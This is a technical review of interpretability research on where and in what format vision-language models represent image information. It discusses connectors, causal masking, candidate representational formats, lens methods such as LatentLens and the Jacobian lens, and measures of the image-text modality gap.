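# Where and in What Format Multimodal Models Represent Visual Information Before Reasoning

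## How an image enters a language model, and what its format could be

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. Most VLMs join a vision encoder, which turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), to a language model, which processes those vectors in one sequence with the vectors that represent words. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to know what form the visual information takes by the time the model works out an answer. It might be something close to words, a code for meaning shared by images and text, or a visual code that the language model can use even though it matches nothing in text.

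The running example is a picture of a red square to the left of a blue circle, with the question "What is left of the circle?" To answer "a square", a model has to find the circle, find what is to its left, and name that shape. Each step could happen in a different part of the network and use a different kind of representation.

### From pixels to an answer

The usual encoder is a vision transformer. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes, it divides the image into non-overlapping square patches, flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. A 336 × 336 pixel image with patches 14 pixels wide yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. Self-attention then lets every patch vector take in information from every other, so a vector from the edge of the square can already reflect that there is a circle to its right.

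These vectors do not fit the language model, which expects inputs of a different length. A small trained network, the connector, maps them across. In the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, the encoder produces $v_1, \dots, v_{T_v}$, the connector turns each $v_i$ into $p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$, and the language model's own embedding table turns the words of the question into $e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}$. The input is simply the two lists end to end:

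$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$$

An image token is the vector that represents one patch at any layer of the language model. Query tokens are the vectors at the positions of the question.

The connector can be simple. Krojer and colleagues trained only a three-layer network, adjusting it on captioned images until the frozen language model gave the captions' words a higher probability. This worked even with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, though a model acting as judge rated the resulting captions at 4.4 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 with encoders trained on images paired with text. The frozen language model can use the connector's vectors, which is a reason to suspect that they resemble the vectors text produces. This isn't proof, since a network may respond sensibly to inputs unlike any that text would produce.

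In each layer of the language model, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well a "query" vector computed at one position matches a "key" vector computed at another. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token, the last position of the prompt, by an output matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. Anything the image contributes to the first word of the answer must therefore reach this vector. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes: a direct pathway, on which the final token receives visual information from the image tokens, and a text-mediated pathway, on which the tokens of the text query receive it first and the final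 token gets it from them.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into a single image token, and a mechanism called DeepStack that feeds features from several depths of the encoder into several layers of the language model. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), the original DeepStack supplies higher-resolution crops at the later layers, while the features Qwen adds there keep the same grid and number of tokens. In such models, a change in an image token between two early layers may come from new input, so a researcher cannot attribute it to the language model's own processing without checking.

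### What the causal mask rules out

A language model learns to predict the next word, so it must not see that word in advance. A causal mask in the attention step prevents this. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) writes it out for image tokens followed by text tokens:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

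Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and contents of all positions, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns an entry of $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero, so position $i$ draws only on itself and earlier positions, in every layer and therefore in the whole stack. *What's in the Image?* (2024) points out that when the image comes first, information can flow from image to question, from image to answer and from question to answer, but not from question to image. In the running example, the image tokens are therefore identical at every layer whether the user asks "What is left of the circle?" or "What colour is the circle?", and the model can select what matters for the question only at the question tokens or later.

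In models that apply the mask to image tokens, a patch cannot use information from later patches. If the patches arrive row by row, the square's patches cannot use information from the circle's patches in the same row, which come after them. In these models, only the vision encoder lets every patch use information from the whole image.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti et al., 2026) measured how the order of image and question affects the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B. It compared each image token with the one the model builds from the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and the difference from 1 came from the system prompt, a fixed instruction before the image. With the question before the image, similarity fell to 0.86 on average and to 0.62 in the most affected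 patches. Putting the question first unexpectedly lowered accuracy from 0.351 to 0.270 on NaturalBench, a benchmark where one wrong answer fails a whole group of related questions. Three of the four other models tested also did worse with the question first, and Gemma-3-27B showed no significant difference. Most model cards, the developers' notes on using a model, recommend putting the image first. In experiments that follow this advice, the model encodes the image tokens without access to the question.

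### Vision added later, vision from the start

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes an "adapter" architecture, in which a pretrained image encoder passes its output, usually through a connector, to a language model. All three models it studies have this design, but their training histories differ. Qwen2-VL was built from a language model trained only on text, while Gemma 3's language model was pretrained on images as well. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on interleaved images and text, with the loss computed only on the text tokens. A natively trained model may still have a separate encoder. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, and as having a vision encoder that feeds a causal language model.

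Papers use the common labels "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) uses "late fusion" to mean joining a pretrained language model to a separately pretrained encoder. Developers built LLaVA, an open model used in many interpretability studies, this way. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) instead classifies LLaVA as early fusion, because the model combines image and text vectors before the language model's first layer.

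Training history may well affect format. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* argues that the adapter approach forces rich visual signals into an existing language space, which would favour a text-like result. The results of *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) are consistent with this. When the language model had already been trained on text, a pretrained encoder did worse than one trained from scratch, mostly on charts, on reading text in images and on questions that depend on visual detail. The two encoders did equally well when the language model also started from scratch. The paper hypothesises that a model which already relies on text has trouble reshaping pretrained visual features, but accuracy scores cannot confirm this. Even joint training does not make pictures and text equivalent. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models still answer questions about text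 better than the same questions about pictures when the language model learned from both from the start.

### Location, format and use

Three questions about the running example are easy to confuse. Where in the network does the model represent that the square is left of the circle? In what format does it represent this? Does it use that representation to answer?

Where a model holds the visual information it uses depends on the task. Salazar and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of pictures and copied vectors from one run into the other (activation patching), so that the query tokens carried information from one picture and the image tokens carried information from the other. When the model had to name the direction from one shape to another in synthetic two-shape pictures, its answer matched the picture carried by the query tokens in 98% of cases. When it had to name a single shape, its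 answer matched the picture carried by the image tokens every time. The question in the running example gives the direction and asks for the object, so it resembles both tasks and could plausibly involve either set of tokens.

Information is encoded if somebody can recover it from the model's vectors, and used if changing it changes the answer. Experiments miss this distinction more often than any other. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model encoded visual detail but did not use it to answer. The task was to match a marked shape in one picture to one of four shapes in another. For irregular squiggles without a name, Qwen3-VL-2B chose correctly 29.0% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers compared the model's own image tokens and picked the most similar shape, they were right 74.2% of the time. That figure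 comes from the layer where the comparison worked best, which inflates it a little but is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap.

When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct pathway, models switched to the text-mediated one and still answered correctly. A test that blocks a pathway and checks whether performance drops can therefore show what a model is able to do without that pathway, which may differ from what it normally does.

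The question of format comes from an older dispute in psychology over mental imagery. Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images are depictive, meaning that their parts stand for parts of the thing imagined and are laid out as in a picture. Zenon Pylyshyn held that they are propositional, meaning that they are structured descriptions closer to sentences. According to *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025), opinion had largely settled on the depictive view until research on aphantasia reopened the question, because people who report no mental images do almost as well on imagery tasks as everyone else. McCarty and Morales gave language models verbal instructions such as "imagine a D, rotate it to the left, attach a J underneath" and asked what the result looked like (an umbrella). GPT-5 averaged 3.35 points out of 5, against 2.85 for 100 human participants, on a task that psychologists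 had thought impossible without mental pictures. The dispute does not carry over directly to a VLM that is given an image. The psychologists were arguing about images that people form without looking at anything, and they had to infer the format from behaviour, whereas researchers can read and overwrite a VLM's vectors. A VLM's format can also be partly depictive and partly propositional, since image tokens keep the grid of the picture while the vector at any point of the grid may lie close to a word.

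### Four candidate formats

In a text-like format, the vectors at the square's patches lie close to those the model builds when it reads "red" or "square". The weak version of this claim is that image tokens are near text representations, whatever else they contain. The strong version is that only information words can carry survives, so the model can't tell apart two different squiggles that a caption would just call "a squiggle". The matching experiment by Shahgir and colleagues is evidence against the strong version as a claim about what image tokens encode. The strong version is more plausible as a claim about what the model uses by default, since the same models did far better on stars and circles than on squiggles. Fine-tuning can change even that default. Models fine-tuned on the matching task itself outperformed models that had learned invented names for the shapes, and the image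 tokens of the task-tuned models decoded less distinctly into words.

A shared semantic format represents meaning the same way whether it came from an image or from text. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) contrast a model that uses such a format with one that keeps a separate subspace for each type of input. They test for a shared format by checking whether an image's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to that of an unrelated caption.

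$$\mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{image}}, h_{\text{own caption}}) > \mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{image}}, h_{\text{other caption}})$$

This criterion is easy to meet because it requires only relative closeness. The shared format also overlaps with the text-like one, because Wu and colleagues expect the dominant training language, usually English, to shape the shared space. But a format can be shared without being text-like. In the middle layers of BLOOM, a multilingual text model, sentences lay close to their translations, although the nearest vocabulary items were mostly symbols without clear meaning. Pictures and text could similarly lie close together without being near meaningful words.

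In a modality-specific format, the language model can extract "red" and "square" from the image tokens, but the vectors representing them don't match those it builds from the words. Nikankin and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced the components that process the picture with those that process an equivalent text, and the model's performance collapsed. The components that process the question were interchangeable between the two versions of the task.

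A symbolic index is a vector that marks which object or position is meant, without encoding colour or shape. A model needs something like this to bind features to objects, so that it can distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, argue that Qwen2-VL-7B uses spatial position for this purpose. They report that, at the final token, the position of the object to be described becomes distinguishable in the middle layers, and its colour and shape only later.

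The four formats can coexist, so evidence for one format at one layer does not rule out the others. Nikankin and colleagues observed that image tokens grow more similar to their textual counterparts towards the later layers, so a single patch may change format between layers. A single vector can also hold both an index and a description of content if the model adds the two together, as Assouel and colleagues suppose.

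Researchers can detect an index by swapping activations between runs. Suppose a second picture has a green triangle where the first has its circle, and a blue circle further to the right. The same question now has the answer "triangle". If the final token holds the content of the answer, copying its vector from the second run into the first changes the first answer to "triangle". If it holds an index, the copied vector refers to "the object in the middle", the model looks up that object in the first picture, and the answer is "circle". The table applies this and similar reasoning to the running example.

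| Format | Decoding | Swapping activations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-like, weak sense | Words such as "red" and "square" come out near the top at the square's patches | A vector from the words "green triangle", placed at the square's patches, makes the model answer "triangle" | Nameable content is easy to report; nothing follows for content without a name |
| Text-like, strong sense | The same words come out, and no method can tell apart two shapes that share a name | As in the weak sense; exchanging two shapes that share a name changes nothing | The model fails where no word fits, and improves once it has learned a name |
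| Shared semantic | Picture and matching description lie closer together than mismatched pairs; readable words are likely but not required | Vectors can replace each other in both directions, picture for text and text for picture | Similar answers and similar errors for a picture and its description |
| Modality-specific | A classifier trained on image tokens finds colour and shape; one trained on text does not carry over | Picture-to-picture swaps change the answer, text-to-picture swaps do not | Accuracy can differ between picture and text; details without a name can be usable |
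| Symbolic index | Position is recoverable whatever the colour and shape | The answer changes to the object that the first picture has at the copied position ("circle") | Mix-ups among features that are present, such as "a blue square" |

Some of these cells distinguish the formats better than others. A failure to decode words from image tokens is weak evidence, because a method that compares the tokens with the wrong reference vectors will find no words in them. For the same image tokens, Krojer and colleagues found very different shares to be readable depending on whether they compared them with isolated vocabulary items or with words in the context of a sentence. A successful swap is also limited evidence, because both the text-like and the shared semantic format predict it. Wu and colleagues showed pictures with two colours to Chameleon, a model trained on images and text together, and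 replaced the vectors at one colour's patches with the vector for another colour's name. At the best layers, the model reported the new colour and still reported the second colour correctly in over 80% of 48 cases. This shows that the model accepts a word in place of a patch, but not that ordinary patches produce anything like that word. In behavioural tests, correct answers distinguish the formats least well, since "a square" is the right answer under all of them. Errors are more informative. Answering "a blue square" suggests a failure of binding, while a wrong answer about a shape that has no name suggests a reliance on words.

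## Reading image tokens through the language model's own words

One way to find out what an image token represents is to look up the words it most resembles inside the language model. Interpretability researchers call the methods that do this lenses, and Krojer and colleagues show that they share a common form. A lens takes the vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ of the image token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, together with a set of candidate descriptions $d_j$, each of which has a reference vector $r_j$. It scores every candidate with a similarity function $f$ and returns the $k$ candidates that score highest:

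$$s_j = f\big(h_i^{(\ell)}, r_j\big), \qquad \text{output} = \{\, d_j : s_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest scores} \,\}$$

The lenses differ mainly in their reference vectors. The embedding lens uses the rows of the input embedding table $E$, which are the vectors of words before the model has processed them. The logit lens uses the rows of the output matrix $U$, with which the model scores possible next words after its last layer:

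$$s_j^{\text{embedding}} = \cos\big(h_i^{(\ell)}, E_j\big), \qquad s_j^{\text{logit}} = h_i^{(\ell)} \cdot U_j$$

Both have the same two weaknesses. They can only return single vocabulary items, many of which are word fragments. They also compare every layer with the same references, although a language model's representation of a word changes considerably between the first and last layers.

LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues propose, takes its references from words in context. It first runs a large collection of captions through the language model and stores the vector at each word, at several layers. It then compares an image token at layer $\ell'$ with all of them:

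$$s_{j,t,\ell} = \cos\big(h_i^{(\ell')}, r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at word $t$ of caption $j$ in layer $\ell$, which can differ from the image token's layer. The output is a word and the caption it comes from. For a patch on a church tower, one of the closest matches was "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks.

### How many image tokens match a word

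Krojer and colleagues trained connectors for nine combinations of three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) and three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). Because the frozen language models had learned only from text, they could not have adjusted their representations to suit images. They also applied the lenses to six off-the-shelf VLMs, most of which had language models that were also trained on images. They took the references from 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions in the Visual Genome dataset and stored at most 20 contexts for each vocabulary item.

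The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether a lens had produced a sensible description. They showed it the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the lens's top five words. The token counted as interpretable if at least one word was related to the region. To check GPT-5's judgements, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and it agreed with their majority vote in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68.

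LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable on average across all 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. The older lenses also varied far more between models. With the embedding lens, 34–62% of tokens were interpretable in the OLMo combinations but fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 ones. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers of every controlled combination and rose to 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo ones. With LatentLens, almost all nine combinations stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer. Each value for one model at one layer comes from 100 patches, so differences of a few points between layers mean little, but the gap between the lenses is too large to be sampling noise.

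The Tuned Lens is a known remedy for the logit lens's weakness in early layers. It learns a correction for each layer, $\hat{h} = h + Wh + b$, and applies it before the output matrix. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million image tokens and found that it hardly helped.

| Language model and encoder | LatentLens | Tuned Lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 72.3% | 25.2% | 34.3% |
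| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 74.3% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B + DINOv2 | 77.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B + SigLIP | 62.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

The training target probably explains this. The Tuned Lens learns to reproduce the model's final output at each position, which is a prediction of the next word. That prediction has no clear reason to describe the patch at an image token, so approximating it more closely may not necessarily describe the patch better.

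Part of LatentLens's advantage may come from its candidates. The older lenses choose from the whole vocabulary, and their answers include punctuation, pieces of program code and fragments of words in other languages. LatentLens can only choose among the 26,862 vocabulary items that occur in descriptions of pictures, and it passes complete words to the judge. Restricting the older lenses to the same items would show how much of the gap this explains. The candidates can't explain the whole gap, because with the same references and judge, the share for an OLMo-7B and CLIP connector rose from about 12% after 100 training steps to 71% at the end of training.

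DINOv2 learned from images without any text, yet its tokens were about as interpretable as those of the other encoders, and with LLaMA3 they scored 15 points higher than SigLIP's. An encoder therefore doesn't need to be trained on text for its image tokens to resemble words. The connector doesn't need to be powerful either. When Krojer and colleagues replaced the three-layer connector between CLIP and OLMo-7B with a single linear map, the share of interpretable tokens changed by no more than 0.2 points. A linear map can only rotate, stretch and shift the encoder's space as a whole, so the encoder must already arrange its vectors roughly as the language model arranges words in context.

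Results for the off-the-shelf models were more mixed. LatentLens made 86% of tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 78% in Molmo-72B, but only 55–62% in Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues don't explain the low scores of the last two models. Size alone can't be the reason, given the result for Molmo-72B. A language model that trains on images for long enough may develop its own format for them. In the one relevant controlled test, unfreezing OLMo-7B during training instead raised the interpretable share by 5.5 points, but that training was short and used only captions. The overall figure of 68% thus depends heavily on nine small models that Krojer and colleagues trained in one particular way, and it is weaker evidence about the larger models that people use.

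### An early match with the middle layers

LatentLens stores references from several layers, so it can also show which stage of text processing an image token resembles. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input lie closest to text representations from the middle of the network, rather than to those from the input, a result they call the Mid-Layer Leap. In OLMo-7B with SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of an input image token came from layer 8. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the nearest neighbours came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer. All six off-the-shelf models also showed the leap, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it reached only layer 4.

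They suggest that image tokens arrive already contextualised. A word's input vector is the same in every sentence, and the language model needs several layers to work out what the word means in a particular one. An image token has already been through the encoder's self-attention, so the token for a patch of the red square may be more like the vector for "red" after those layers than like its input vector. This would also explain why the embedding lens finds so little, since it compares image tokens with words' input vectors, which carry no context.

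Krojer and colleagues support this by measuring how closely each token's vector matches its own vector at the input. The cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens, but often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers for image tokens. However, image tokens might keep their direction simply because their vectors are long, often ten to a hundred times longer than those of text tokens in these models. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and an output of ordinary size hardly changes the direction of a very long vector. The stability also isn't a general property of image tokens, since their similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model had trained on images.

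The finding of an early match does not depend on the finding of small drift. The paper also looked for a few extreme dimensions that might dominate the cosine similarities and found no systematic sign of them. Still, the depth at which images and text align depends on the method. Evidence from sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into learned features, places the alignment later.

### When a lens returns the next word

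Pictures of written text show most clearly how the logit lens can mislead. In one picture containing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" for the image token on that word, while the logit lens returned "potato". The model had apparently recognised the word and then predicted what often follows it. The logit lens uses the output matrix, which scores possible next words, so it should be expected to return such predictions, particularly in late layers.

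Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, give a different account of why the logit lens fails. They argue that training pushes image tokens too close to text, so that a general linguistic bias covers up the visual content. To isolate the bias, they embedded captions from the pretraining data and computed the directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ along which the text vectors vary most. These top directions were nearly the same for every text dataset they tried, which is why the authors take them to reflect language in general. They then removed an image token's component along the first $k$ of them, with $m$ the mean of the text vectors:

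$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((v - m) \cdot u_i\big)\, u_i$$

Before the removal, the logit lens at layers 26–28 mostly returned function words and punctuation. Afterwards, it returned "doorway", "man" and "refrigerator" for patches where it had returned "a", "in" and "by".

These readings come from 11 patches in four images, so they illustrate the claim but can't establish how often it holds. They also fit a simpler account, which the couch example suggests. If late layers prepare the next word at every position, and "a" and the comma are among the most likely next words almost anywhere, then removing the directions that common words share would uncover whatever else the vector contains, even if language had not overwritten vision. The behavioural results are stronger evidence. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the removal reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object from 35.2% to 29.8%,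 so the removed directions do influence what the model writes. Comparing this with the effect of removing other directions along which the tokens vary as much would help show whether a text bias in particular is responsible. The claim is also only about what hides the content. The hidden content was itself readable as a word, since "refrigerator" came out through the same output matrix as "by".

Lenses can also map a whole image into words. *Reading Images Like Texts* (ICLR, 2026) turns images into maps of text tokens and tracks how the maps change with depth. It reports that the model recognises an object in two stages, first its attributes and then, in deeper layers, its meaning. On this account, the patches in the running example would read as "red" before "square". The LatentLens results agree only in part. Colour words fell from 5–6% of matches in early layers to about 3% in late ones,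 but nouns made up 45–50% throughout, and most matches at every depth named something concrete and visible. An apparent sequence of stages can also be an artefact of the lens. If the reference vectors suit late layers better than early ones, an object's name will seem to emerge gradually even when the information was there from the beginning.

### Following a vector to the output

The Jacobian lens corrects for this change of coordinates between layers. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates how a small change to a vector at layer $\ell$ would alter the vectors at the last layer, and uses this average effect in place of all the layers in between:

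$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average is over positions $t$, positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and a thousand prompts. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The top words are those that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The paper uses images very little. In one introductory example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises an image of a face, but the experiments on verbal report and internal reasoning use text prompts.

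Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to image tokens in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a connector of 50 million. They tested whether the language model builds concepts from raw visual features or receives them from the connector, and conclude that the concepts arrive from the connector and the language model only translates them into its own vocabulary. In their main example, a photograph of a dog on grass, the Jacobian lens reads the dog's patches as "dog" from layer 12 of 78, while the patches around them still read as "grass". With the logit lens, "dog" starts to rank first on the dog's patches only in the middle layers, a pattern that Neo and colleagues (2025) also reported for LLaVA and that suggests the language model builds the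 concept. However, a classifier trained on the connector's output could already separate object from background almost perfectly, and no later layer improved on it by more than 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The result fits the early match that LatentLens found, since in both cases information about objects is present well before the logit lens shows it. But the researchers used the lens to compare only two words they had chosen in advance, "dog" and "grass", so the result doesn't show that "dog" would have come first among all the words in the vocabulary. The separation of object from background also doesn't show that the connector's output identifies the object as a dog.

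More fundamentally, the Jacobian lens cannot settle the question of format because it labels a vector "dog" if the remaining layers would turn it into "dog", whatever the vector looks like now. A modality-specific vector that later layers translate into words could get this label just as a text-like one could. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) defines two versions of the lens. One is for tokens inside the language model and gives image tokens, text tokens and formatting tokens equal weight in the average. The other goes back through the connector to the patches of the vision encoder. This second version assigns words to vectors that the language model never receives in that form, but these labels don't show that the encoder represents images as text.

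The method also depends on treating the language model as approximately linear. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which estimates a single linear map from image tokens to the answer for a given question, warns that the model's response resembles a smoothed step, which makes estimates of the Jacobian noisy. A small change to a vector may have no effect or may change the answer, depending on the vector's starting value. Averaging over many inputs reduces the noise, but the average effect may not hold for any particular image.

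### From a matching word to a text format

LatentLens does compare image tokens directly with text representations, so a match found with it is better evidence about format. How much better depends on how close the match is, because a lens always returns the nearest words, even if none is near. In a typical middle layer of several of the controlled models, the similarity between an image token and its best match clustered in two ranges, 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so these matches are real. But a similarity of 0.4 means that the matching direction accounts for only 16% of the image token's squared length. The rest could be noise, visual detail, position, or a format unrelated to words.

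The remainder matters for images like the squiggles that Shahgir and colleagues used, which image tokens distinguish but ordinary words don't. A lens that can answer only in words would return something like "line" or "curve" for all of them, and a judge would be right to accept it. The logit lens does produce more distinctive words for shapes with names than for shapes without them, but poor words for a squiggle reflect the vocabulary as much as the token. Even for the running example the lens would be imprecise, because words for shapes made up less than 1% of LatentLens's matches. LatentLens notes that the captions may explain why most matches are nouns, and they could also explain why so few are words for shapes.

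The judging criteria were also lenient. They allowed words for things elsewhere in the picture, and counted as an abstract match "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". A token on the red square would pass if the lens returned "circle" or "geometry". About two thirds to three quarters of the accepted words were concrete, meaning they named something visible in the region, so the leniency inflates the result but doesn't account for most of it.

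Krojer and colleagues also trained a connector on a different task, in which the model had to say whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the image. None of its top five matches were the same as the captioning model's, and the judge accepted only a handful of generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Yet the judge rated about 38% of the tokens interpretable, against 72% for the captioning model. Scores in the thirties, such as those of Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, may therefore reflect very little specific content.

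The same experiment suggests that the match with words may come from caption training, and that a language model may not require it of every input. A connector that learns from captions is trained on how well a language model can describe the picture, which favours vectors that resemble words. Training a connector to answer "top" or "bottom" favours them much less. An informal observation in the appendix of the LatentLens paper also supports this explanation. Krojer and colleagues trained models to name the colours of the tiles in a mosaic one after another, and expected the image tokens to line up with the colour words in the embedding table. Fewer tokens had interpretable neighbours than with natural photographs, even though the task was close to copying patches into words. The paper gives no figures for this test, which predated LatentLens, so the image tokens may still have matched colour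 words in context.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the part of the vector that resembles a word. In their summary for lay readers, Krojer and colleagues write that their hypothesis, that a language model makes sense of images by "translating" them into meaningful words, "proved correct". But the paper lists among its limitations that they did not study whether the interpretations affect what the VLM does. The captioning scores give some reason for doubt. LLaMA3 had more interpretable tokens with DINOv2 than with SigLIP (77% against 62%) but, like the other two language models, wrote much worse captions with DINOv2. If the model relied on the readable words, one would expect the better-matched tokens to give better captions. They might not if DINOv2's tokens match words that are related but imprecise, which a lenient judge would accept. In pictures of written text, for instance,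 DINOv2's tokens matched generic words such as "screenshot", while CLIP's matched the words on the page.

The LessWrong post *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens* applies the Jacobian lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B. It reports that the model ignored visual evidence when it answered a yes/no question about an object, but answered almost perfectly when the question offered a choice, such as "is this a lamp or a dog?". The relevant content could be read with the lens and edited inside the model. This is one person's informal experiment on an old model, but it shows that whether a readable word influences the answer can depend on how the question is phrased. Krojer and colleagues say their own measurements could be connected to behaviour by removing the interpretable and the uninterpretable image tokens separately and comparing how much each removal harms the model's answers.

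## How close image and text representations lie, layer by layer

A lens finds the word nearest to an image token, but doesn't show whether image representations in general lie close to text representations. Researchers have measured this in many models, but their results seem to conflict. Some find that image tokens come to match text only about two thirds of the way through the language model, while others find a match at the input. Much of the conflict depends on what each measure leaves out.

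### The measures and a worked example

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Since a picture has hundreds of tokens and a caption perhaps a dozen, researchers often average each set first. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, do this at every layer $\ell$, with $\bar p^{\,\ell}$ the mean of the image tokens and $\bar t^{\,\ell}$ the mean of the text tokens:

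$$\mathrm{sim}^{\ell} = \cos\big(\bar p^{\,\ell}, \bar t^{\,\ell}\big)$$

A second measure is the distance between the centres of the two groups. For $n$ pictures $x_i$ and their captions $y_i$, the modality gap is the length of

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

Shuffling the captions would leave $\Delta$ unchanged, so it contains no information about whether a picture lies near its own caption.

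Neighbourhood overlap compares pictures and text indirectly. For each picture, it finds the $k$ most similar pictures and the $k$ captions most similar to the picture's own caption, then counts how many of those pictures have their captions in the second list. A fourth approach uses sparse autoencoders to break vectors down into features and checks whether pictures and text activate the same ones.

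These measures can disagree. Suppose a model represents pictures of a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, and a description of each, as vectors with three coordinates. The first coordinate is 3 for pictures and −3 for descriptions, the second is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the third is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The picture of the red square is then $(3, 1, 1)$ and its description is $(-3, 1, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is $(-9+1+1)/11 = -0.64$, whereas the similarity between the pictures of the red square and the blue circle is $+0.64$. Yet changing red to blue adds $(0, -2, 0)$ for both pictures and descriptions, so a later layer that reads colour from the second coordinate would work equally well for both.

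Now suppose that descriptions store colour and shape in two additional coordinates. The picture of the red square becomes $(3, 1, 1, 0, 0)$ and its description $(-3, 0, 0, 1, 1)$. The groups are as far apart as before, but a layer that reads colour from descriptions would get only zeros from pictures.

| Measure | Same coordinates for both | Separate coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres | 6 | 6 |
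| Overlap of the two nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine of the red square with its own description | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Cosine of the red square with "blue circle" | −1 | −0.82 |
| Cosine with its own description after subtracting each group's centre | 1 | 0 |

Image and text representations may share a semantic format, with a constant offset that marks the modality, or each modality may have its own format. We can distinguish these arrangements by testing whether a picture's representation is closer to its own description than to other descriptions, or by removing the offset before comparing the modalities. The size of the gap between the two groups doesn't distinguish the arrangements, and neither does neighbourhood overlap, which only shows that the groups are organised alike.

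### From CLIP's modality gap to frozen language models

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the modality gap in CLIP, whose separate image and text encoders are trained to give matching pairs similar vectors. These vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, and for 5,000 captioned photographs, the centre of the image vectors was still 0.82 from the centre of the text vectors. The paper traced this gap to a "cone effect": a deep network squeezes its outputs into a narrow range of directions, even before training. When the same network was initialised 25 times and given the same data, each copy produced a different cone. A gap can therefore arise without any difference in modality, and CLIP's training objective then preserves it.

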